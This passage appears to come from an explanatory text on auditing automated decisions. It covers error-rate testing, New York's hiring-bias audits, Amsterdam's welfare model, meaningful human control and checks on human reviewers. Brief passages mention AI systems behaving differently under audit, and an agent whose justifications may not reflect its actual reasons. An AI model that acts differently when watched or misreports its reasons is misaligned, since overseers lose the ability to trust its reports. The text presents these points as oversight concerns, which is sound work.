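The auditor could also prepare 300 applications on which the lender's policy leaves no doubt about the correct decision. A model that fails in 1% of such cases would still get all 300 right about 5% of the time if the trials are independent, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. A perfect score is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%. Auditors can estimate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

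A lender that decides 50,000 applications a year could make 500 mistakes at an error rate of 1%. Inferring that rate from trials assumes that the trials resemble the lender's real applications and are independent. Trials using 300 slightly different versions of one application would not be independent.

Far fewer than 300 test cases may be relevant to the refused applicant. If only three had both a low income and a missed payment, correct answers on all three would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% for people like her.

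An auditor can also check a lender's decisions against actual repayments, but only for loans the lender granted, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender could learn more by granting loans to a small random sample of the people its model would refuse, though it would lose money on many of them. A system may also behave differently under audit than in ordinary use.

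### New York's bias audits

New York City requires group comparisons for some hiring software. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers that use this software must commission an independent audit every year, publish impact ratios by sex and race, and notify applicants. The law sets no minimum ratio. Employers that break the law face fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers as if they were applying for jobs. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because it covers only software that has a dominant role in a decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its software does. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use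 the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was required.

Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but an employer with a poor ratio has a reason to keep it private, since publishing it could help somebody sue for discrimination. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors reported that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them.

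Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. Each audit contains many ratios, so an audit can have one below 0.8 even if most of its ratios are higher.

Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose that in the loan example, besides the 100 applicants known to be in group B, another 50 did not state their group. If all 50 belonged to group B and the lender refused them all, that group's approval rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.5. If the lender approved them all, the rate would be 63%, higher than group A's.

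Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if they assumed the worst about every missing applicant. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest.

Some audits revealed nothing about the software because the auditor used randomly generated scores instead of real applicants' scores. For tools that score candidates, the law also requires a count of how many people in each group scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top tenth could publish a good ratio on this measure and still exclude most of one group. The lender's auditor should therefore measure approvals at the 40% threshold the lender uses.

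The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, which works poorly for software that applicants often don't know about. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of this enforcement. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), his team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the department had found one. The department had received two complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three-quarters of the auditors' test calls went to the wrong place, and that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". The department has since promised to adopt most of his recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting,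 which carries out such audits itself.

A similar law for lending would need to prevent lenders from deciding what it covers. It could require each lender to declare its software to the regulator and file every audit in a public register, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend for hiring. Selective publication would then be much easier to spot.

### What more access adds

Employers in New York usually rent their hiring software, so neither they nor their auditors can normally inspect the model or its training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four types of access, listed in the first four rows of the table below. Interviews with staff are also useful.

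| Access | What the lender's auditor could do | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: queries only | Run paired tests and cases with known answers | Failures on applications she didn't think of |
| Grey-box: some internal information | See that a change raised the risk from 41% to 55%, though both lead to a refusal | The calculation behind the change |
| White-box: all weights and internal activity | Search systematically for applications that the model gets wrong | Why the lender chose this data and threshold |
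| Outside-the-box: code, documents, training data, internal tests | Discover that the training data included hardly any young borrowers | Whether staff follow the documents |
| Staff interviews | Learn how loan officers really handle complaints | Anything staff conceal or don't know |

An auditor who can only query a model can find failures, but she can't prove that there are none, because she can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. White-box access makes the search more efficient, because she can use the model's weights to calculate how a small change in each input would affect the output, and follow the changes that lead towards a mistake.

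The auditor can also look for evidence that an influence is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. In the loan case, the auditor could train a second program to work out applicants' religion from the network's internal activity. If the second program did no better than guessing, that would be stronger evidence than a series of paired tests that religion has no effect, but not conclusive, since a better program might succeed.

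Companies worry that auditors with this much access will leak their models. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their analyses on the company's own servers without copying the weights, or work on site under confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors and nuclear inspectors do.

More recent proposals also take account of time. Full access is of limited use to evaluators who don't have time to design a test, fix its faults and run it again. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) rate access by what evaluators can do with the model, what they learn about it and how long they have. For example, two outside organisations that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release had less than a week.

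Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, link access to the conclusions an auditor may draw. They propose four levels of assurance for companies that develop the most capable models:

- **Limited:** a few weeks of queries and some internal information. The auditor can find glaring problems but takes most of the company's statements on trust.
- **Moderate:** months of work with some internal access, company documents and interviews across departments. She can find favourable tests that the company picked out, and differences between its policies and its practice.
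- **High:** several years with full access and continuous monitoring. She can detect most concealment.
- **Very high:** continuous checks by several independent teams, with unannounced inspections, meant to catch even sophisticated deception.

In January 2026 they considered the upper two levels not yet feasible. A lender is much easier to audit than a company training general-purpose models, because it makes one type of decision and its regulator can demand the files. The moderate level seems a realistic standard for a lender.

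Auditing still needs outsiders, even though they have less access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that a company's own teams can see the most of a system's workings, but external researchers and users often find behaviour that controlled tests miss.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tested its software more thoroughly than most organisations do. The city wanted a model to flag welfare applications for investigation, so that it could investigate fewer people and find more errors. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable additive model. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

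The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged applications again, without consequences for the applicants, to see which ones the model had flagged wrongly. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the results and calculated four measures of fairness for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
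|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the last is worse for Dutch ones. The city chose to equalise the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. As in the dispute over COMPAS, no model could have satisfied every measure, so an auditor who reports only one may be reporting the one that makes the model look fairest.

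None of the model's 15 features recorded an applicant's sex, ethnic background or any other legally protected characteristic. A paired test on ethnic background would therefore have found nothing wrong, and only the comparison between groups revealed the problem.

To correct the gap in wrongful flags, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to the others. It did the reverse among cases that had not needed investigation. The gap nearly disappeared, but the share of flags that were wrong now differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and parents fared worse compared with people without children.

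From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all new applications. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, which were hardly more likely to find errors than those caseworkers had started. In November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. Guo and Geiger (2025) described the project in *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, published in MIT Technology Review in June 2025.

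The extra investigations probably occurred because a threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applications. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may be chance, since the pilot lasted only three months.

Data-protection law prevented the city from giving the journalists individual records. Instead, the journalists sent the city their tests, and officials ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. This is a practical way to audit private data, but the journalists had to trust the officials' figures. They saw no sign of manipulation, though the city could not reproduce how it had split the data into training and test cases. For an earlier investigation in Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports had sought the training data, the model file and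 the code, and could experiment on the system itself.

The Amsterdam case shows that a model can pass a careful test and fail a few months later on new applicants. It does not prove that fair models are impossible. The city discovered the problem in a short pilot, rather than after years of relying on the model.

### Is proven reliability enough?

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors may rely on an unexplained system if rigorous tests have shown that it works. People expect experts to explain their advice because they are thinking of fields like structural engineering, where experts know why a bridge will stand. Medical knowledge is much less complete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise moods for decades without being sure why it works.

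London also pointed out that plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons treating breast cancer used to remove as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the disease returning. Clinical trials later refuted that theory. If a readable model misses more tumours than an opaque one, choosing it for its readability could lead to deaths.

He set conditions for trusting an accurate model. Developers should test it on several sets of data and compare it with current practice in trials. Doctors should use it only for the task on which it has proved reliable, and someone should keep checking it afterwards.

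The main reply is that a system that is reliable in one setting may not be in another. A medicine acts on human bodies, which differ less between hospitals than records, equipment and treatment do. For instance, the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk was accurate only while hospitals gave those patients intensive care. Critics add that an accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if the doctor acts on it sensibly, and doctors may ignore or misuse advice they can't understand. Blackman reviewed the debate in 2025 and found the case against opaque systems compelling when those systems act on their own, but not as a case against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

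The lender would face the same problem if interest rates doubled. Its model might have been accurate for years, but borrowers with ordinary incomes could now begin to default, and the lender would notice only after it had made the loans. Managers who could read the model might see in advance that it did not account for interest rates. However, reading a model does not always reveal such problems. Amsterdam's model was readable, and the city still did not foresee the reversal.

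London's comparison with medicines is weakest for refusals. A doctor who prescribes lithium can watch how the patient responds and stop if it doesn't help. When the lender refuses an applicant, it never learns whether that person would have repaid. Unless it lends to some of the people its model rejects, it has no direct evidence that its refusals are reliable, however well the model predicts defaults among the customers it accepts.

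## What meaningful human control requires

A lender may know from tests how often its model makes mistakes but still lack *meaningful human control*, the usual term for having someone really in charge of the model. In the most influential account, a system is under meaningful human control if it responds to the relevant human reasons and its results can be traced to a person who understands it. Neither condition explicitly requires explanations, so a lender might be able to meet both with a model that nobody can interpret.

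### From weapons to loans

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Critics feared that such weapons could not reliably tell civilians from combatants, and that there might be nobody to hold responsible after an unlawful killing. Some also thought it wrong in principle to let a machine decide who dies. The British campaign group Article 36 and others combined these objections into a demand that people stay in control of lethal decisions, and so remain morally responsible for them.

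Many governments and scholars accepted the demand without knowing exactly what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed the two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* to make it precise. They wrote mainly about weapons and self-driving cars, but said their ideas apply equally to automated decisions based on machine learning.

Laws on loans, jobs and benefits use different terms for a similar idea. The AI Act requires "human oversight" of high-risk systems, and Colorado's new statute requires "meaningful human review". Unlike an army that has killed someone, a lender can reverse its decision, so it can exercise some of its control afterwards, through complaints and reviews.

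### The UN talks

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. On 4 September 2026, its expert group agreed on a definition of these weapons and a set of elements for a possible agreement (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Halfway through the review conference in November, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement, but the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate one (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The parties decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block a mandate. Russia and the United States are among the states that consider existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint in March.

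The technical requirements changed between drafts. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", understandable interfaces and investigations of possible violations, but did not use the words "explainable", "traceable" or "auditable". It also called on states to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. French and European judges have similarly restricted software that rewrites its own rules.

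The July 2026 draft went further by requiring the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Some governments replied that these terms have no agreed meaning in the laws of war. An automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that on 3 September the chair kept the paragraph and added a clarification of what the terms require. The elements that the group adopted the next day are not a treaty, so they do not oblige any government to make its weapons explainable or let outsiders audit them.

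### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from a theory of when people are responsible for their ordinary actions, which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. In that theory, people can be responsible even if everything they do has a cause. What they need is *guidance control*, which has two parts:

- The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, so that in a wide enough range of situations the person would act differently if there were a strong reason to.
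- The process must be the person's own.

Suppose a woman with a severe fear of open spaces sees an injured man in the street. She knows that she ought to help and that it would be safe, but she cannot make herself go out. Her decision process does not respond to a strong reason, so she is not responsible for staying inside. A brainwashed person fails the other condition because someone else created his decision process, even though it may respond to reasons very well.

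A decision-making process becomes a person's own when she accepts, on good evidence, that her choices affect the world and that others may hold her accountable for them. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result.

Fischer and Ravizza were describing processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to people and machines that act together. In the loan case, the process behind a refusal includes the model, the credit records, the staff and the complaints procedure. Responding to reasons becomes the *tracking* condition, and ownership becomes the *tracing* condition.

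### Tracking

A system tracks a reason when it would behave differently if the reason were different. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to define knowledge. A working thermometer tracks the temperature because its reading would change if the room were warmer. A broken thermometer does not track the temperature, even if its reading happens to be correct.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from those of huskies. Most of the wolf pictures it had learned from had snow in the background, so it was detecting snow and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

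The lender could have the same problem. Suppose 95% of the low-income borrowers in its training files applied by phone, and 95% of the others applied online. A network might learn to rely on how borrowers applied instead of their income. It would look almost as accurate as a network that used income, but its accuracy would fall if the lender closed its phone line.

Meaningful human control requires a system to track both the reasons of the people in charge and the facts. The table applies this requirement to the lender's original logistic regression and the applicant with an estimated risk of 60%.

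| What is different | What the lender has reason to do | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| She has missed no payment, and her record is correct | Grant the loan | Estimates 35%, so the lender grants it |
| She has missed no payment, but her record includes a stranger's | Grant the loan | Still estimates 60% |
| She missed the payment because her bank's computers failed | Reconsider | Still estimates 60% |
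| The managers decide to accept risks of up to 65% | Grant the loan | Still estimates 60%, now below the threshold |

In the two middle rows, the model fails to track a relevant fact, but the lender may still do so. If an employee handling a complaint can check the record with the credit bureau, hear about the bank's failure and reverse the refusal, the process as a whole responds to both facts. The complaints procedure is therefore part of the lender's control over its model.

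A lender can also improve tracking by limiting the cases its model handles. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that if a self-driving car cannot deal safely with cyclists, giving it its own lane might keep it under control. Similarly, if a lender's model is unreliable for self-employed people, the lender could send their applications to staff.

### Tracing

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of an accident. She is still responsible, because her responsibility traces back to her choice to drink when she knew she would be driving.

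Several people make the earlier choices behind an automated system. The tracing condition requires that at least one of them understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and how it may affect people. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

Suppose the lender's data scientists know the model is unreliable for self-employed applicants but assume the credit manager will allow for this. The manager accepts responsibility for the refusals but believes the model works for everyone. No one person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so nobody meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

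People who use a system also have a duty to check beforehand that it will let them do what they ought to do. For instance, a pilot who relies on software to steer the aircraft away from collisions cannot examine that software when a collision is seconds away. She depends on earlier checks by herself and others, and the designers have a duty to make such checks possible. A supplier that rents a neural network to lenders but forbids them to test it would fail in that duty.

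### Why a person in the loop is not enough

A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot finish without her. A loan officer who clicks "confirm" whenever the screen shows a red light is in the loop, but she may not have the information or authority to do anything else. Even if she can stop a refusal, she lacks meaningful control if she misunderstands what the model can do. Blaming her for a wrong refusal would be unfair. Convicting someone in her position of a serious offence would also be hard to justify in court, because criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act otherwise.

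Some scholars of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The scholar Roorda replies that commanders can keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures before they deploy a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance. But they doubt that commanders without much better training can judge everything this would require, including whether an enemy could take over the weapon's software.

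A fully automatic loan refusal may be under better control than one that an officer signs off without checking, if somebody has tested the model, restricted its use and accepted responsibility for the results.

### What a missing rationale does to each condition

Suppose the lender now uses the neural network whose estimate for a low-income applicant rises from 20% to 60% because of one missed payment. Nobody has stated a reason for that increase.

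Tracking does not depend on a stated rationale. Behavioural tests can show whether a decision responds to a fact, but only if the auditor thinks to change that fact. She would discover the reliance on phone calls only if she varied how people applied and kept their incomes the same. An explanation can suggest which facts to vary, even if it is too unreliable to establish which ones affected the decision. The researchers who built the wolf program used LIME to show that it relied on snow.

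The auditor also needs to know which reasons the network is supposed to track. The design rationale gives the general ones, such as lending only to people who will probably repay. But nobody at the lender had a view on how much a missed payment should count against someone with a low income. The auditor can therefore establish that the network responds to missed payments and compare its estimates with actual defaults, but she has no intended weight to compare with the weight the network gives them.

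Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons, so on their account some auditability is part of control. A lender that deletes old versions of its model would fail this condition for past loan refusals, even if every refusal was sound.

Opacity does more damage to tracing. The manager who approves the network can learn about its capabilities from its error rate and the groups for which it works badly, but she cannot foresee how it will treat an unusual applicant. If she had approved a scorecard instead, she could have read the weight for a missed payment and objected to it before the first refusal. She will probably learn of a bad pattern in the network from the people it has harmed. How much this matters depends on how thoroughly the lender has tested the network and how much the applicants vary.

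### Is an explanation necessary for control?

The tracing condition requires an understanding of the system's capabilities and effects. This understanding may be quite general and need not include an explanation of every output. If control did require such explanations, no lender could keep control of an opaque model, and Robbins would be right to exclude such models from lending.

The main argument for demanding more is that someone who has to accept or reject a system's recommendations in individual cases needs enough information to assess whether the recommendations are correct (Veluwenkamp, 2022). Without it, she cannot tell when to intervene, and nobody can fairly hold her responsible for failing to.

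This information need not describe the model. A loan officer could reach her own view from the applicant's payslips and payment record. An explanation becomes important when her view differs from the model's output, because she cannot tell from the 60% figure alone whether the model used something she overlooked or made a mistake.

How much a person must understand about the system depends on their role. The manager who approves it needs to know how it behaves in general, and the officer who can overrule it needs to be able to judge the individual case. An applicant who asks why she was refused needs more than the manager's general knowledge, because the fact that the model is usually right does not explain her refusal.

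Human control seems possible even when nobody can explain individual outputs. Suppose the lender uses the network only for loans of up to €500, tests it every month, and has an employee who does not see the network's estimate reassess everyone it rejects. Nobody can explain the 60% estimate, but the process responds to the relevant facts, and the manager who set it up understands its limits. The example is convincing largely because the employee has reasons for the final refusal. Without the reassessment, the lender would have to rely on its tests alone, and it would have a much weaker claim that someone controlled each refusal.

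### Is an explanation sufficient?

An explanation is not enough to give a person control over a decision. A loan officer who can read every weight in the model has no control over a refusal if the lender does not let her change it.

Robodebt, which spread people's annual income evenly over the year, shows that a system can be easy to explain and still fail the tracking condition. Any official could have explained how it calculated a debt. But entitlement to benefits depended on when people had earned their money, and an average could not reflect that.

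### Whose reasons, and which kind

Robodebt did serve one purpose, recovering money for the government. Whether it tracked the relevant reasons therefore depends on whose reasons were relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that the reasons be human but otherwise leave this open, and accept that people with different values will disagree. They do say that a self-driving car should follow the public rules of the road instead of one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. By the same logic, a lender's software should put discrimination law before the wishes of the lender's managers.

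Veluwenkamp finds a further ambiguity between people's motivating reasons and their normative reasons, which are good reasons to act. Other writers on meaningful human control wanted systems to follow people's intentions and plans, but Veluwenkamp argues that systems should follow good reasons, because the theories of responsibility behind the account are about good reasons. Manipulated people still act on their own beliefs and desires, but they are not responsible because they no longer respond to the good reasons they have.

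Suppose the credit manager believes that people who move house often are bad payers and has the developers build this into the model, but the evidence shows that she is wrong. An auditor who compared the model only with her intentions would find no problem, because it does what she wants. On Veluwenkamp's view, however, the model fails the tracking condition.

His view has an awkward consequence in a case that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss. A commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, for the advantage it gives her. They hold her responsible and count the weapon as under her control, since it serves her purposes. But if tracking means responding to good reasons, the weapon seems to be outside meaningful control, although she is plainly to blame. Her responsibility would have to come from her earlier choice to use the weapon, just as the drunk driver's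 comes from an earlier choice.

Veluwenkamp also argues that the account cannot be neutral between moral theories. In many versions of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, the same facts give everyone the same reasons. A system that tracked those reasons would track everybody's at once, so tracking could not help identify who was responsible for the system.

An auditor does not have to settle this dispute. She can compare the model's decisions with the lender's policy to see whether the model departs from the manager's instructions. She can then compare the policy with the law and the evidence to see whether the manager is wrong about people who move house.

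### Agents that take many steps

Both conditions are harder to meet when there is no single decision to examine. Suppose the lender uses an AI agent that requests documents, checks them, sends reminders and closes inactive files. It asks most applicants for one extra document, but asks people with foreign payslips for three. Each request looks sensible, but 30% of the people with foreign payslips give up, compared with 10% of the others. The lender has refused none of the people who gave up, so comparing refusal rates would not reveal the problem.

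*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that step-by-step supervision cannot solve this. If staff must approve each request, the lender loses the benefit of using an agent, but if they check only monthly totals, they find the harm after it has happened.

The reasons a system should track can be proximal or distal. A proximal reason is close to a single action, such as the need to check one payslip. A distal reason is a broader plan, value or commitment, such as giving everyone an equal chance to complete an application. A self-driving car may brake correctly every time and still fail to serve its passenger's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. The lender's agent likewise has a good proximal reason for each request but fails to track the distal one.

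Baum and colleagues propose that people set a *normative agenda* before the agent starts. It specifies the agent's rules, limits and values, and when the agent must hand a case to a person. The lender might allow the agent two document requests per application and require it to send the file to an employee if a third seems necessary. Staff would later inspect the records and revise the agenda. A human assistant would pick up many of these expectations from training and conversation, but the lender has to write them down for an agent.

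The arrangement can fail in four ways. The lender may leave out an important rule, or put it into instructions that do not capture its meaning. The agent may break the rule, or the staff may miss the breach when they inspect the records. An auditor can check for each fault separately, which makes it easier to establish who should have prevented it. But the inspection would rely partly on the agent's own justifications, which may not reflect its actual reasons, so the lender should also keep records that the agent cannot write or alter.

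For harm that occurs anyway, Baum and colleagues propose "strict moral answerability", under which the person who set the agenda must answer for the result even if she was not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. The applicants who gave up would then have someone to complain to. Answerability alone would not satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who want tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm. A manager who must answer for an agent she does not understand has a motive to prevent harm but may not know how.

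## Checking whether human reviewers are in control

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly,
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output,
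- interpret the output correctly,
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all,
- stop the system.

Article 26 also requires the lender to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For credit scoring, both duties start in December 2027. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) proposes questions for firms to ask themselves about Article 14, such as whether their screens offer several possible outputs instead of one, and whether more than one person oversees each case. A lender could give good answers to all of them and still not know whether its loan officers catch any mistakes. The Act lists what overseers must be able to do but sets no minimum for how often they succeed.

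### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under the GDPR's ban on certain fully automated decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when their customer ratings were too low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber during a deactivation, which became permanent if their ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automatic decisions, which dated from 2018 to 2022.

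The French regulator, CNIL, had received the drivers' complaint, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes the main fault as the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The Dutch authority found that there had been no human review, so it did not have to judge the quality of one.

Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Records of who approved each deactivation, and what they reviewed before doing so, would be the best evidence on the disputed cases.

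Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that a token review would not have been enough either. The Dutch authority argued in draft guidance of March 2025 that reviewers must have real power to overrule the software and must use that power when necessary, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

Token reviews are harder to prove than missing ones. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but review time alone would not reveal whether a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each case also misses most of the errors.

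### Counting corrected and spoiled decisions

Suppose the lender's officers review 10,000 of the model's decisions in a year, of which 500 are wrong. They reverse 30% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the right ones.

| | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Reversed | 150 | 190 | 340 |
| Left unchanged | 350 | 9,310 | 9,660 |

The officers correct 150 wrong decisions and reverse 190 right ones. The lender ends up with 540 errors, of which the officers missed 350 and introduced 190. That is 40 more than before the review, even though the officers were fifteen times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one.

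Review reduces the number of errors only if

share of wrong decisions reversed / share of right decisions reversed > right decisions / wrong decisions

The right side is 9,500/500, or 19, but the officers' ratio is only 15. Reviewers have to be more selective as the model improves. If the lender improved its model until only 100 decisions were wrong, the officers would need a ratio of 99. At their present override rates, they would correct 30 wrong decisions, spoil 198 right ones and leave the lender with 268 errors instead of 100.

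These sums treat all errors as equally bad. If the lender thinks a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval, it should count the two separately.

Most operators could easily count how many decisions their staff reversed, which here is 340, or 3.4%. But that figure doesn't show whether the reversals removed errors or added them. If all 340 original decisions had been wrong, the lender would be left with 160 errors, and if all had been right, it would have 840.

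### Finding out which reversals were right

To learn whether review helped, the lender needs the right answer only for the 340 reversed decisions, since review did not change the others. It could ask experienced staff to decide those cases again without seeing what the model or the first officer decided. They would find 150 good reversals and 190 bad ones. If good and bad reversals were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time, so review probably did make the decisions worse.

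This would not reveal the 350 errors that the officers let through. Those errors are scattered among 9,660 unchanged decisions, so a random sample of 500 would contain only about 18. Planted test cases are more efficient. The lender prepares applications with a clear right decision, attaches a wrong output to each, and mixes them in with the real ones. If officers reverse 60 of 200 planted errors, they catch 30%, with a 95% interval from 24% to 36%.

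Planted cases are less useful for measuring how often officers reverse correct decisions. In this example, review does harm if officers reverse more than about 1.6% of correct decisions. Even if they reversed 40 of 2,000 planted cases with correct outputs, the interval would run from 1.4% to 2.6%, so the lender still couldn't be sure whether review was doing harm. Re-examining the reversals of real decisions works better.

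| Figure to collect | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed and reversed, for each officer | The decision log |
| Reversals that corrected or spoiled a decision | A second, independent decision on every reversed case |
| Share of errors caught | Planted cases, or second decisions on a sample of unchanged cases |
| Time spent and documents opened | The log of the officer's screen |

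Airports have long tested their staff this way, with software that adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The method has a known weakness, which is that people miss fewer targets when targets are common. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the lender plants too many errors, its officers will expect them and search harder than usual. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) also warns that planted defects can make reviewers seem better than they are. Adding 200 planted errors to 10,000 real decisions raises the share of wrong outputs only from 5% to about 7%, which should not change the officers' behaviour much.

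Planted errors also tend to be obvious, like a misread income, because the tester has to be sure of the answer. The lender should plant some errors that officers can find only by checking outside the file, such as another person's missed payment listed as the applicant's.

### Reviewers who follow the machine, and reviewers who don't

Automation bias takes two forms, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. People overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured the second form in 2023, when 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 45%.

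*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that people assessing tissue samples were similarly drawn towards the AI's answer, and more strongly under time pressure. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, which protects them from its mistakes but may also lead them to ignore good advice. In the loan example, ignoring good advice would raise the number of spoiled decisions.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment with people who make hiring and lending decisions for a living. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first asked 528 people to act as applicants. These people added up numbers for five minutes as a work test, then received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back. The researchers trained two types of model to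 predict the results from facts such as age, education and income. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, which the "fair" models left out.

In summer 2023, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Germany and Italy each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the people they picked had performed well. About a third had no AI, a third saw grades for each applicant from a fair model, and a third saw grades from a generic model. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

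Without AI, the professionals favoured women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair models. The generic models strongly favoured men, and the professionals who used them discriminated against women, despite the warning. They followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones. The fair models did not reduce nationality bias, and the professionals' own preferences influenced their choices just as much with an AI as without one.

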